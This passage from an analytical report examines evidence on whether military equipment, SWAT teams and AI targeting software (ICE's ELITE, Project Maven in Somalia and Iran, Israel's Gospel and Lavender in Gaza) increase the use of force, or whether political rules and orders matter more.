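In *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, Lowande followed individual items through 3.8 million archived records. About one in five weapons left an agency's inventory within five years because the agency had returned or destroyed it. Anyone reconstructing past inventories from a single list would have recorded some departments as never owning equipment they had held for years. In *Re-evaluating police militarization*, Mummolo notes that these losses were also related to policing outcomes, so they bias the results rather than only adding noise.

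Lowande then studied the 2015 recall in which the Obama administration made several hundred police departments give up certain items, such as tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Compared with departments that kept similar equipment, these departments had no detectable change in violent crime or officers' safety.

| Study | What it compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
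| Delehanty and colleagues | Counties in four states | More killings by police where more equipment went | County data from unreliable lists |
| Bove and Gavrilova | Counties across the country | Slightly less crime, no change in suspects killed | County data from unreliable lists |
| Gunderson and colleagues | Individual agencies, newer records | No reduction in crime | Records still have gaps |
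| Lowande | Departments that lost equipment and similar ones that kept it | No change in crime or officers' safety | Losing equipment may not undo what receiving it did |

The claim that military equipment cuts crime has not held up under re-examination. The re-examinations measured crime and officers' safety, but mostly did not test whether the equipment makes police more violent. *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (University of Michigan, 2020) points out that the bad records undermine the evidence for that claim too. The recall does not settle the question either, because a department that has lost a grenade launcher still has its rifles, its training and its raiding habits.

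Other findings are mixed. In a working paper, Ajilore found fewer incidents of force where departments had acquired military vehicles and more where they had a SWAT team. Cole (2021), who campaigns in Oregon to demilitarise the police, summarises a study by Carriere and Encinosa in which armour and protective clothing were associated with fewer assaults on officers, and surveillance equipment and robots with more. Better information may have drawn officers into encounters they would once have avoided, which is close to what critics fear from AI analysis. However, the study relied on the same programme's records.

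Police continue to receive this equipment regardless of the evidence. Reason (2025) reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to determine within 90 days how military assets and training could help local police prevent crime.

### SWAT teams

SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams have military-style training for sieges and gun battles. Peter Kraska and Victor Kappeler surveyed American police departments in towns of at least 50,000 people for *Militarizing American Police* (1997). By 1995 about nine in ten had a SWAT team, and the average team was deployed roughly four times as often as in 1980. About three-quarters of deployments were to serve warrants, mostly in drug raids. *War Comes Home* (2014), an American Civil Liberties Union study of more than 800 deployments by 20 agencies, found much the same.

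Those were samples, whereas Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, had a complete record for one state. For several years Maryland law required every police agency to log each SWAT deployment with its reason and outcome. The law has since lapsed, but the records cover about 8,200 deployments over five financial years, or four to five a day. The Appeal's *A new study reveals that police militarization does not keep anyone safe* quotes data from Utah that show a similar pattern.

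| Where | When | To serve warrants | For emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments in towns over 50,000 (Kraska and Kappeler) | 1995 | About 76% | About 17% (sieges and hostage-takings) |
| 20 agencies (ACLU) | 2011–2012 | 79% (searches only) | 7% (sieges, hostage-takings and active shooters) |
| All of Maryland (Mummolo) | 2010–2014 | 92% | 5% (sieges) |
| Utah | Published 2015 | 83% (drug searches only) | Under 5% (violent crimes in progress) |

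In Maryland the teams forced their way in on 68 percent of deployments and made an arrest on 64 percent. They fired shots in about a hundred deployments, and someone died in about nine. Teams also went out more often in areas with larger shares of Black residents, even after Mummolo adjusted for crime, unemployment, education and income in the places where he had figures for all four.

It is hard to tell whether the raids replaced ordinary searches or added to them, because the counts leave out warrants that ordinary officers served. Suppose a department searched 200 homes for drugs in 1985, always with a knock on the door, and 200 in 1995, half of them with a SWAT team. Violent searches would have replaced milder ones at 100 homes. If the total had instead risen to 300, some of those searches might never have happened without the team. Police use more force in both cases, but in the second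 they may also use it on people they would previously have left alone.

Some evidence supports that second history. Delehanty and colleagues cite accounts of departments that began SWAT raids on low-level offenders to train the team and then kept them as normal policy. A practice raid does not replace an ordinary search. But nobody has counted such raids. SWAT teams already existed in the 1970s, and their work multiplied during the war on drugs, when the federal government made drug enforcement a higher priority and helped pay for it. That timing fits the view that rules and orders matter more than tools, though already having trained teams made the new orders easy to follow.

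Ari Maas, a police officer with more than 15 years' service, made the best case for substitution in a reply to Mummolo in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics*. He agreed that SWAT tactics make a bad routine deterrent, but pointed out that serving a warrant can be very dangerous even when it isn't an emergency. He wrote that seven officers were shot in October 2018. On this argument, a SWAT team replaces a search that might have ended in a gunfight.

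If a visible capacity for force usually deterred people from making police use it, officers should be safer where SWAT teams exist or are deployed more often. Mummolo compared each of about 9,000 agencies with itself in 2000, 2004 and 2008, a period in which about 29 percent gained or lost a team. Getting a team did not make officers safer. Violent crime rose by 6.5 percent, or by a statistically insignificant 4.3 percent when he allowed each agency its own trend. In Maryland, 10 percent more deployments changed every outcome by less than 1 percent. Assaults on officers fell slightly when he gave large agencies more weight, so teams may protect officers in big cities. A department may also get a team because it expects more violence, which would hide a benefit. Still, these results count against the idea that a visible capacity for force usually deters people in this way.

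Mummolo also showed people a news story about a police chief asking for more money, with a randomly chosen photograph of the officers. In an online sample, images of militarised police raised readers' estimates of local crime by 8 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. In a larger survey, the most militarised image raised them by only 2.2 points.

### Software that finds people to detain

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests people for deportation, now uses a tool called ELITE, built by the data company Palantir, to find people with little effort. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) summarises reporting on the tool by 404 Media, based on internal ICE documents. ELITE maps possible targets, compiles a file on each person and gives a confidence score for their current address. Its data come from government databases, commercial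 data brokers and the open internet.

Until recently, officers would have had to assemble much of this by hand for each case. ICE has also bought a broader system, ImmigrationOS, from Palantir for almost $30 million and wants an algorithm for "targeting and enforcement prioritization", according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop "ImmigrationOS" for ICE to speed up deportations*.

The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, describes ELITE much more modestly, as a source of cleaned-up addresses that should not be the main basis for any decision with legal consequences. That description keeps it out of the "high impact" category of government AI, which carries stricter oversight. But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues report sworn testimony that officers also use it to find "target rich" areas, where many people with some link to immigration seem to live. *Repression as a service*, a critical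 blog post by Skinner (2026), quotes an ICE official in an Oregon court case who said that officers prefer a denser area to a single pin on the map with perhaps a 10 percent chance that the person lives there. Palantir had warned against using the software to rank places by how many people ICE might detain.

Such a map could change who gets arrested. In an invented example, an officer can visit either a house where a man with a conviction for violence is thought to live, with 80 percent confidence in the address, or an apartment block where 15 people without convictions are thought to live, with 30 percent confidence in each address. The expected number of arrests is 0.8 at the house and 4.5 at the block. Without the map, the officer would probably know about the convicted man from police or prison records and nothing about the block. If headquarters counts arrests, goal displacement leads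 the officer to the block, and the convicted man may benefit.

Better addresses could also reduce force. Officers who know that a family moved away last year don't need to break down the new tenant's door, and a department that sought only people with serious convictions could use the same software to find them faster. The effect depends on what ICE's leaders ask for, and the current administration has asked for mass deportation.

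The evidence on who is pursued is thin. *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, reports that two in three of ICE's street arrests are of people with no criminal record. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the software caused it. Any agency under orders to arrest many more immigrants will run out of those with convictions and turn to the rest, with or without the software. YAC News also reports that ICE pays contractors bonuses for finding people, which would have the same effect.

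The 1033 studies suggest a better way to study ELITE. Researchers would need to know when each ICE field office began using the tool and how many arrests it made before and after, broken down by criminal record and by whether officers had a named person in mind. Offices that got the tool later would serve as the comparison group. None of these data are public, nor is the tool's accuracy or its precise role in arrests. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government has not published the privacy assessment required by law. New recruits also received access before passing their background checks, so the software arrived together with extra officers, and a simple count of arrests before and after could not separate their effects.

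## Somalia: strike counts as rules and tools changed

In Somalia, unlike at ICE, the new software and the new orders arrived at different times. The United States has launched air strikes there since 2007. Presidents have since tightened the rules for strikes twice and loosened them twice, and in December 2017 the Pentagon brought in its first AI for analysing drone video. The campaign can help to test whether political rules matter more than tools.

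The main target is al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's branch in East Africa, which is trying to overthrow the Somali government. A much smaller group, ISIS-Somalia, broke away from it in 2015 and operates from the north-eastern region of Puntland. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) runs the campaign with drones, crewed aircraft and occasional commando raids.

### Counting the strikes

AFRICOM publishes the strikes it acknowledges, and outside trackers compare them with local reports. New America, a Washington think tank, also counts ground raids and unacknowledged strikes reported by credible media. It counted 48 in Obama's eight years, according to Antiwar.com's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 111 Airstrikes in Somalia*. *Exiting Somalia's war* (Walldorf 2026) cites New America's figures of 219 for Trump's first term, 51 for Biden's term, and 198 from Trump's return to early July 2026.

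The yearly figures come from several counts, so small differences between years mean little. The 2018 figure is from New America's *The U.S. Counterterrorism Air War in Somalia Hits All-Time Strike Peak* (2019), the 2019 to 2022 figures are from Air Force Times (2023), the 2023 figure is from New America's *How Many People Does the U.S. Assess it Killed in Somalia*, and the 2024 figure is from Long War Journal's *Trump admin ups the tempo of airstrikes against jihadist groups in Somalia* (2025). The counts differ most for 2020. Air Force Times reports 45 strikes that year, while Garowe Online's *US military reduces airstrikes in Somalia under Biden administration*, using AFRICOM data, reports 72.

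| Period | US strikes | Rules | Maven software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 (Obama) | 48 in eight years | Strict from 2013 | None |
| 2017 | Roughly 35 to 65 | Loosened in March | Arrived in December |
| 2018 | 47 | Loose | In Somalia |
| 2019 | 59 or 63 | Loose | In Somalia |
| 2020 | 45 or 72 | Loose | In Somalia |
| 2021 | 10 or 11 | Strict from January | Available, use not public |
| 2022 | 15 | Strict | Available, use not public |
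| 2023 | 18 | Strict | Available, use not public |
| 2024 | 10 | Strict | Available, use not public |
| 2025 | 123 to 132 | Loosened in February | Available, use not public |
| 2026, to 3 December | 106 or 112 | Loose | Available, use not public |

The 2017 figure is an estimate. New America counted 219 strikes from 2017 through the first weeks of 2021. Subtracting 47 for 2018 and 63 for 2019 leaves 109 for 2017, 2020 and the first weeks of 2021. Between 37 and 64 of those were in 2017, depending on which count for 2020 is right.

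Five counts of US strikes in Somalia in 2025 are close. ACLED has 123, AFRICOM at least 124, New America's *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) 126 operations, DeCamp's *US Launches Airstrike in Somalia During Helicopter Raid Against al-Shabaab* (2026) 128, and Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) 132. They agree more closely than one might expect from the official information. New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* (2025) found that for more than a month early that year, AFRICOM announced strikes without saying how many there had been. At the end of May its commander gave a figure of 25 strikes. His spokeswoman then gave Task & Purpose (2025) a figure of 33, while New America had 34.

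*US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports 106 strikes acknowledged by AFRICOM so far in 2026, and at least 112 by New America's method. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 115 or 122, slightly fewer than in 2025 and far more than in any year before 2025.

Both figures are probably too low. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) describes Somali reports of American strikes in Puntland that November, which AFRICOM denied. It also summarises a Guardian investigation of undeclared drone strikes that the United Arab Emirates flew from a base at Bosaso, which houses an American intelligence centre. Counts of American strikes leave out the Emirati ones, although American intelligence may have helped to find their targets.

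### Who approves a strike

Under the standard Obama announced in 2013, strikes in Somalia required near-certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, and Washington controlled approvals. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). *Somalia's Endless War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that this brought in war-zone targeting rules without a declaration of war. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) explains that the change moved approval from the White House to lower-ranking commanders and required less certainty that civilians would not be killed.

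Biden's administration again required White House approval for strikes in January 2021 and made this formal policy in October 2022. The United States did not strike Somalia between August 2021 and February 2022, according to Long War Journal (2022). In May 2022 Biden gave the military standing permission to attack about a dozen al-Shabaab leaders. But New America's *The Three Kinds of Declared U.S. Strikes in Somalia in 2023* finds that only 3 of that year's 19 strikes and raids targeted leaders. Most of the rest defended allied troops.

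In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's new defence secretary, signed a directive that let AFRICOM's generals approve strikes themselves. The Guardian (2026) describes it as dismantling the safeguards. By March, Long War Journal had counted at least 16 strikes, compared with 10 in all of 2024.

Written rules explain only part of the change in strike counts. Trump personally ordered the first strike of his second term on 1 February, before Hegseth signed the directive, and boasted that Biden had not acted quickly enough against the man targeted. Requiring White House approval does little to prevent strikes that the White House wants. Al Jazeera's *US dramatically escalates air strikes on Somalia under Trump this year* (2025) quotes David Sterman, an analyst at New America, on a "demand signal" from the White House. Presidents who want more strikes loosen the rules, which creates the same reverse-causation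 problem as with arms purchases. Somalia can therefore show whether politics or software mattered more, but it is much less useful for separating the effect of a rule from that of the president who made it.

### Maven at Baledogle

Project Maven's first products were image-recognition models that picked out people and vehicles in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which brings many sources together on one screen, came later. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes the early history from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In December 2017 the software reached Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. Its developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Manson adds that mistakes carried less operational risk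 there.

The early models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, where the training video came from, but nobody has published a figure.

The best-documented example of Maven adding a target comes from Syria. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, American forces were watching his compound when the software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Without the software, the commander might not have considered attacking that vehicle.

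### The before-and-after comparison

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a joint investigation of Maven's early use. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and the investigation compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

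| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, because 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier average per strike. Deadlier strikes account for the other 19.

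The evidence that strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weak. The comparison is between about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). A gap of that size would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time, even if the risk from each strike had not changed. A few very deadly incidents can also strongly affect the number of deaths per strike.

In early 2020, AFRICOM maintained that more than a decade of attacks had killed only two civilians, a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2020), while Airwars estimated that at least 71 to 139 civilians had died since 2007. Airwars' estimates depend on local reports from areas that outsiders can rarely visit. Using one method for both periods makes the comparison fairer, but better reporting in later years could still exaggerate the rise.

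The choice of periods is a bigger problem, because Trump loosened the rules in March 2017. The "before" period contains about 15 months under strict rules and 9 under loose ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under loose rules. Strikes and civilian deaths would probably have risen between the two periods even without Maven. The rule change could also explain the deadlier strikes as well as Maven could, because the new rules accepted less certainty about civilians. The investigation itself mentions the looser rules, along with approval lower down the chain of command and greater use of private contractors.

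It also says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. With a list of those strikes, researchers could compare them with others made in the same months under the same rules. They could also check how often the software detected a target first, as at Barisha, and how often it only confirmed what an analyst had already seen. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, told the investigators that the technology is critical to protecting civilians, but outsiders can't test that claim without the same disclosure.

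### Rules against software

A rough comparison is possible with the longer record, but not with the four years around Maven's arrival alone. Rules and software have changed at different times, so the longer record includes at least one period for each combination of the two.

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 6 strikes a year (2009–2016) | 13 a year (2021–2024) |
| Loose rules | Roughly 35 to 65 (2017) | 55 a year (2018–2019), about 120 a year (2025–2026) |

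Strikes increased at least fourfold under looser rules, whether or not the military had the Maven software. Under strict rules, the strike rate roughly doubled after Maven arrived, but al-Shabaab and the American presence in Somalia had also changed since Obama's first years. Under loose rules, the strike rate in 2017 was similar to the rate in the next two years.

The order of events in 2017 also supports a political explanation, because the United States extended its campaign to a new enemy and attacked on a much larger scale before Maven reached Baledogle. It first struck ISIS-Somalia on 3 November, about a month before Maven arrived. On 21 November, crewed aircraft bombed an al-Shabaab training camp and, by American and Somali accounts, killed more than 100 militants.

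Long War Journal's breakdown by target makes it less likely that better AI increased the number of strikes in 2025 once the rules allowed it, though that remains a possible explanation for the figure of 120 a year. In 2019 it counted 51 strikes on al-Shabaab and 8 on ISIS-Somalia, and in 2025 it counted 54 and 77. The number of strikes on al-Shabaab hardly changed over six years of progress in AI, and almost all of the increase came from the campaign against ISIS-Somalia.

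The comparison for 2026 is less reassuring, because AFRICOM is on pace for more than 70 strikes on al-Shabaab, clearly more than in 2019. By mid-July, 41 of the year's 74 strikes had hit al-Shabaab, and AFRICOM had not declared a strike on ISIS-Somalia for half a year, as New America's *Half a Year Without a Strike on ISIS-Somalia?* points out. Software may have helped find the additional targets. Drones and staff with less to do in Puntland may also have helped, which would resemble the garbage can model's solutions in search of a problem.

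Each strike requires finding a target and getting approval, and the slower step limits the number of strikes. Under Biden, approval was probably the slower step, so software that found targets faster would have made little difference. When generals can approve strikes themselves, the supply of targets matters more. On this view, the rules determine whether AI can increase the use of force at all, and the software could have its largest effect shortly after a government loosens them.

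### What else changed

Changes in American troop numbers are the most obvious alternative explanation for the fall in strikes. About 700 special operations troops worked with Somali forces from 2017 until Trump withdrew them at the end of his first term, mostly to neighbouring countries. Analysts quoted by Garowe Online link the fall in strikes in 2021 to that withdrawal. But Biden sent about 450 troops back in 2022, and there were still only 15 strikes that year, 18 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. The withdrawal may explain part of the fall in 2021, but not why strikes stayed so low.

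Ground fighting also affects strike counts, because allied troops on the attack ask for air support. Puntland's 2025 offensive against ISIS-Somalia partly explains that year's record. But US forces made only 33 strikes in 2022 and 2023, under strict rules, even though the Somali government was fighting a large offensive against al-Shabaab. In 2025, under loose rules, the United States made 77 strikes on ISIS-Somalia alone. The two offensives differed in terrain and enemy, so the comparison only suggests that the rules mattered.

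The perceived threat also changed. Trump's officials describe ISIS-Somalia as a group that sends fighters to kill Americans. Walldorf, who wants American forces to leave, replies that it and al-Shabaab attack almost only local targets. Al-Shabaab has recovered much of the territory it lost in 2022 and 2023 and come within about 20 miles of the capital. These gains give the United States a stronger reason to strike than it had in 2023. Sterman thinks drones are not particularly effective at destroying al-Shabaab. If so, that reason may remain however many strikes there are.

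Aircraft are the hardest factor to check because AFRICOM no longer says which units or aircraft carry out its strikes. Reaper drones and crewed aircraft both took part in the campaign before 2021, so the return to frequent strikes did not need a new kind of weapon. The number of aircraft available may have changed, however.

Requests from the Somali government are poor evidence that American strikes were needed. Somalia requested the 21 November 2017 strike, and AFRICOM announced many of its 2020 strikes as joint operations with the government. But Jethro Norman, a researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies, told The Guardian that American officers sometimes call Somali officials an hour before a strike and ask them to sign a paper. In those cases, the Americans have decided to strike before they ask.

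Looser rules have also weakened the checks after a strike. On 15 November 2025 an American attack on the southern town of Jamaame killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children, according to a Guardian investigation. AFRICOM confirmed strikes in the area but acknowledged no civilian deaths, and six months later The Guardian found no sign of an official inquiry. AFRICOM had stopped publishing casualty estimates in May 2025, so anyone repeating Airwars' comparison for 2025 and 2026, when the software was far more capable, will have no official figures to compare with local reports.

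## Gaza and Iran: wars in which software proposed the targets

In Somalia, the number of strikes depended mostly on how easily commanders could get approval. In Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, political leaders wanted a very large bombing campaign from the first day, so finding enough targets became harder than getting approval. The Israeli and American armed forces both used software for much of that work.

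Israel went to war after fighters led by Hamas, which ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Almost any government would have answered such an attack with force, whatever software it had. The war in Gaza therefore provides evidence about how targeting software affects the amount of force used, but hardly any about how it affects the decision to go to war. The United States had much more choice about attacking Iran, so that attack could in principle provide evidence about both.

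### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender rates people. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from two investigations that +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, published with the Hebrew site Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. *‘Lavender’* (2024, reprinted by Transcend Media Service) drew on six officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) noted that it couldn't verify their accounts.

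Lavender looks for traits shared by people the army already considers militants, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. It then looks for the same traits in everyone else and gives almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the probable method from an Israeli officer's presentation. The method needs confirmed examples of militants but not of civilians, so the software has little information about which of the traits are also common among harmless people. The officers said the software wrongly flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. At its peak, the software marked about 37,000 people.

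Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does this, but did not confirm any further technical details.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. Its statement, published in the Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), denies that the army uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. The military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says that analysts independently verify every target and commanders assess each strike individually. It also denies having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

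The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, said that officers set the threshold, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The evidence that a scoring tool existed is therefore strong. The evidence about how officers used it comes from the six anonymous accounts, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used any of these tools.

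The army has been much more open about the Gospel. In November 2023 it said that the system produced targets quickly, with great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to civilians. According to the Hamas-run authorities in Gaza, Israel had killed about 14,800 people by 23 November, some 6,000 of them children. Israel estimated at the time that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants.

### Why Israel did not run out of targets

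Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that there had been times when the army created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its new AI-based target centre produced 100 a day. That would be a more than 700-fold increase, but the lower figure probably describes a quiet year. Israel struck more than 10,000 targets in Gaza in the wars of 2008, 2012 and 2014, which would have taken two centuries to prepare at 50 a year. The number of targets struck is a fairer measure, and the table gives +972 Magazine's totals with daily averages calculated from them.

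| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 190 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 430 |

The air force struck targets no faster in the 2021 war than in earlier ones, although the new target centre was already working. In 2023 it struck them at more than twice its previous highest rate and kept this up for five weeks. Intelligence sources said it had run out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. By mid-December 2023 it had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

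+972 Magazine suggests that the Gospel explains why the supply of targets lasted. But the army had also adopted a more permissive rule for what counted as a target, which takes very little software. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were "power targets", high-rises and public buildings that Israel destroyed partly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, compared with nine in the whole 2021 war. A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza had some connection with Hamas, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could do it.

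The army also dropped steps that took time. Emptying a tower block before an attack used to take two or three hours of phone calls, warning missiles and checks by drone. In 2023 the air force's chief of staff said it no longer made small warning strikes on roofs "where there is an enemy".

Software probably mattered more for the bombing of family homes. In earlier wars Israel had mostly reserved such attacks for senior commanders, and intelligence officers built a case against each of a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, including junior members it had never routinely tracked and couldn't identify. About two weeks into the war, after a manual check of several hundred names found that Lavender was right 90 percent of the time, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind them.

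By these accounts, the army changed its policy before it automated, as in Somalia, where the rules loosened months before Maven arrived. Lavender had only been an aid to analysts until the army changed its rule, and the same tool then led to far more strikes. But the new rule would have had little effect if the army had had no way to find tens of thousands of unknown men. The generals may have adopted it partly because they knew such a tool existed, though the officers' accounts don't cover their reasons.

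The officers also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another said that some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If the first officer is right, much of that bombing happened before the army approved the automatic use of the lists, and Lavender can explain less of it.

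### Pressure to fill the list

The supply of targets and the demand for them influenced each other. A senior officer said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets. On days when nobody scored high enough, the team attacked people with lower scores. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Staff in the army's target centre said their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, an example of goal displacement like the use of body counts in Vietnam.

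These accounts come close to what critics of quick, easy analysis fear. Aircraft were available, the target list was short, and an officer could lengthen it in a few minutes by lowering the threshold for force. The people he added had been below that threshold the day before, and nothing about them had changed. But this happened during a war, and the officers who lowered the threshold were following a political order to do as much damage to Hamas as possible.

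The senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, as in the army's sample, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The share of errors was probably higher whenever officers lowered the cutoff score, because the people they added looked less like known militants.

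In the experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel, people often resisted a machine's advice. But the officers said that in Gaza their superiors told them to treat Lavender's choice much like an order. Kahn and colleagues pointed out that individual caution makes little difference under such a procedure.

Officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, having previously allowed none. It cut the number to five after a week and then raised it again. For some senior commanders it allowed more than 100. By comparison, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of the American-led campaign against Islamic State, said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that allowing 15 needed permission from the head of US Central Command. A fixed number saved time, since nobody had to weigh each house separately. The military denies,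 in its statement, that it makes such judgements by category.

The estimates of civilian harm may also have been too low. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time working out how many people were in a house. The officers said that an inaccurate automatic calculation replaced much of this work. The army also used mobile phone locations to keep a live map of how many residents had left each of 620 blocks in Gaza. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity. A block full of people with dead phones could look empty, and the estimate of civilian harm from attacking it would then be too low.

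Software that proposed targets did not bring more precise weapons either. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. American intelligence estimated that about 45 percent of the munitions Israel's air force used in Gaza were unguided. The Israeli military says that a clear majority were guided and that its pilots drop the others accurately. When software produces targets faster than factories produce guided bombs, an army must either leave some targets alone or attack them less precisely.

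### How Maven turns data into a strike

The Maven Smart System brings most of the steps from observation to attack onto one screen. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and CSIS reports that the number has since grown.

Suppose a drone films a coastal road in Iran. Image-recognition software picks out a truck that looks like a missile launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst checks this identification against radar or intercepted signals on the same map, and accepts or rejects it. If the analyst accepts it, Maven lists the aircraft, ships and missile batteries that could hit the truck, and recommends a ranking based on time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says this used to take eight or nine separate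 systems, with people moving the information between them by hand.

Maven also contains a large language model, which was Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war. Analysts can question it in ordinary language, ask it to find patterns in thousands of detections, or have it draft possible courses of action. An official at the agency that supplies the Pentagon's satellite imagery told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

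Maven's ranking covers only how best to hit a given target. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British practice, a legal adviser judges whether forces could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser judges whether they should. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose help a peace settlement needs, or lose an army the cooperation of local people who give it information. There is no fixed rule for weighing such effects. If software cuts every other step to minutes, the policy adviser's judgment becomes the slowest step, and commanders will be tempted to rush it.

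### What the strike figures measure

DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports more than 5,500 targets by 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes Stanley's figure of 13,000 in 38 days. Together with CSIS's figure for the first day, these figures show that the campaign slowed down.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
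|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next ten days or so | About 4,500 | About 450 |
| Remaining 27 days | About 7,500 | About 280 |

CSIS estimates that the thousand strikes on the first day were ten times what had been possible before Maven, but it doesn't show how it reached that estimate. The implied earlier limit of around 100 targets a day looks low beside the 190 a day that Israel hit in Gaza in 2012 with a much smaller air force, though Gaza is tiny and close to Israeli airfields. Armed forces also usually prepare first-day targets in advance, so the thousand strikes may have depended as much on weeks of preparation as on speed that day.

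The army's comparison of 20 people with 2,000 measures the staff needed for the same work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the smaller team only matched the one that handled urgent, fleeting targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A hundredfold saving in staff and a tenfold rise in strikes can both be right, because each strike also needs an aircraft or a missile, which software doesn't supply.

American officers say the main benefit of AI is that it saves time. At the start of the war, Admiral Cooper said that AI helped leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. Stanley argues that people and machines will catch each other's mistakes. Some of the time saved protects American crews. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, cites the head of Air Force special operations, who said that warnings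 of Iranian threats now reach the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. AI analysis can therefore reduce an attacker's own casualties, one of the consequences of using force that matter most to voters.

CSET suggests that decision-support software could also shorten the 72-hour cycle that the American military has used for decades to plan daily flights. The main obstacle is that much of the necessary data sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep for themselves.

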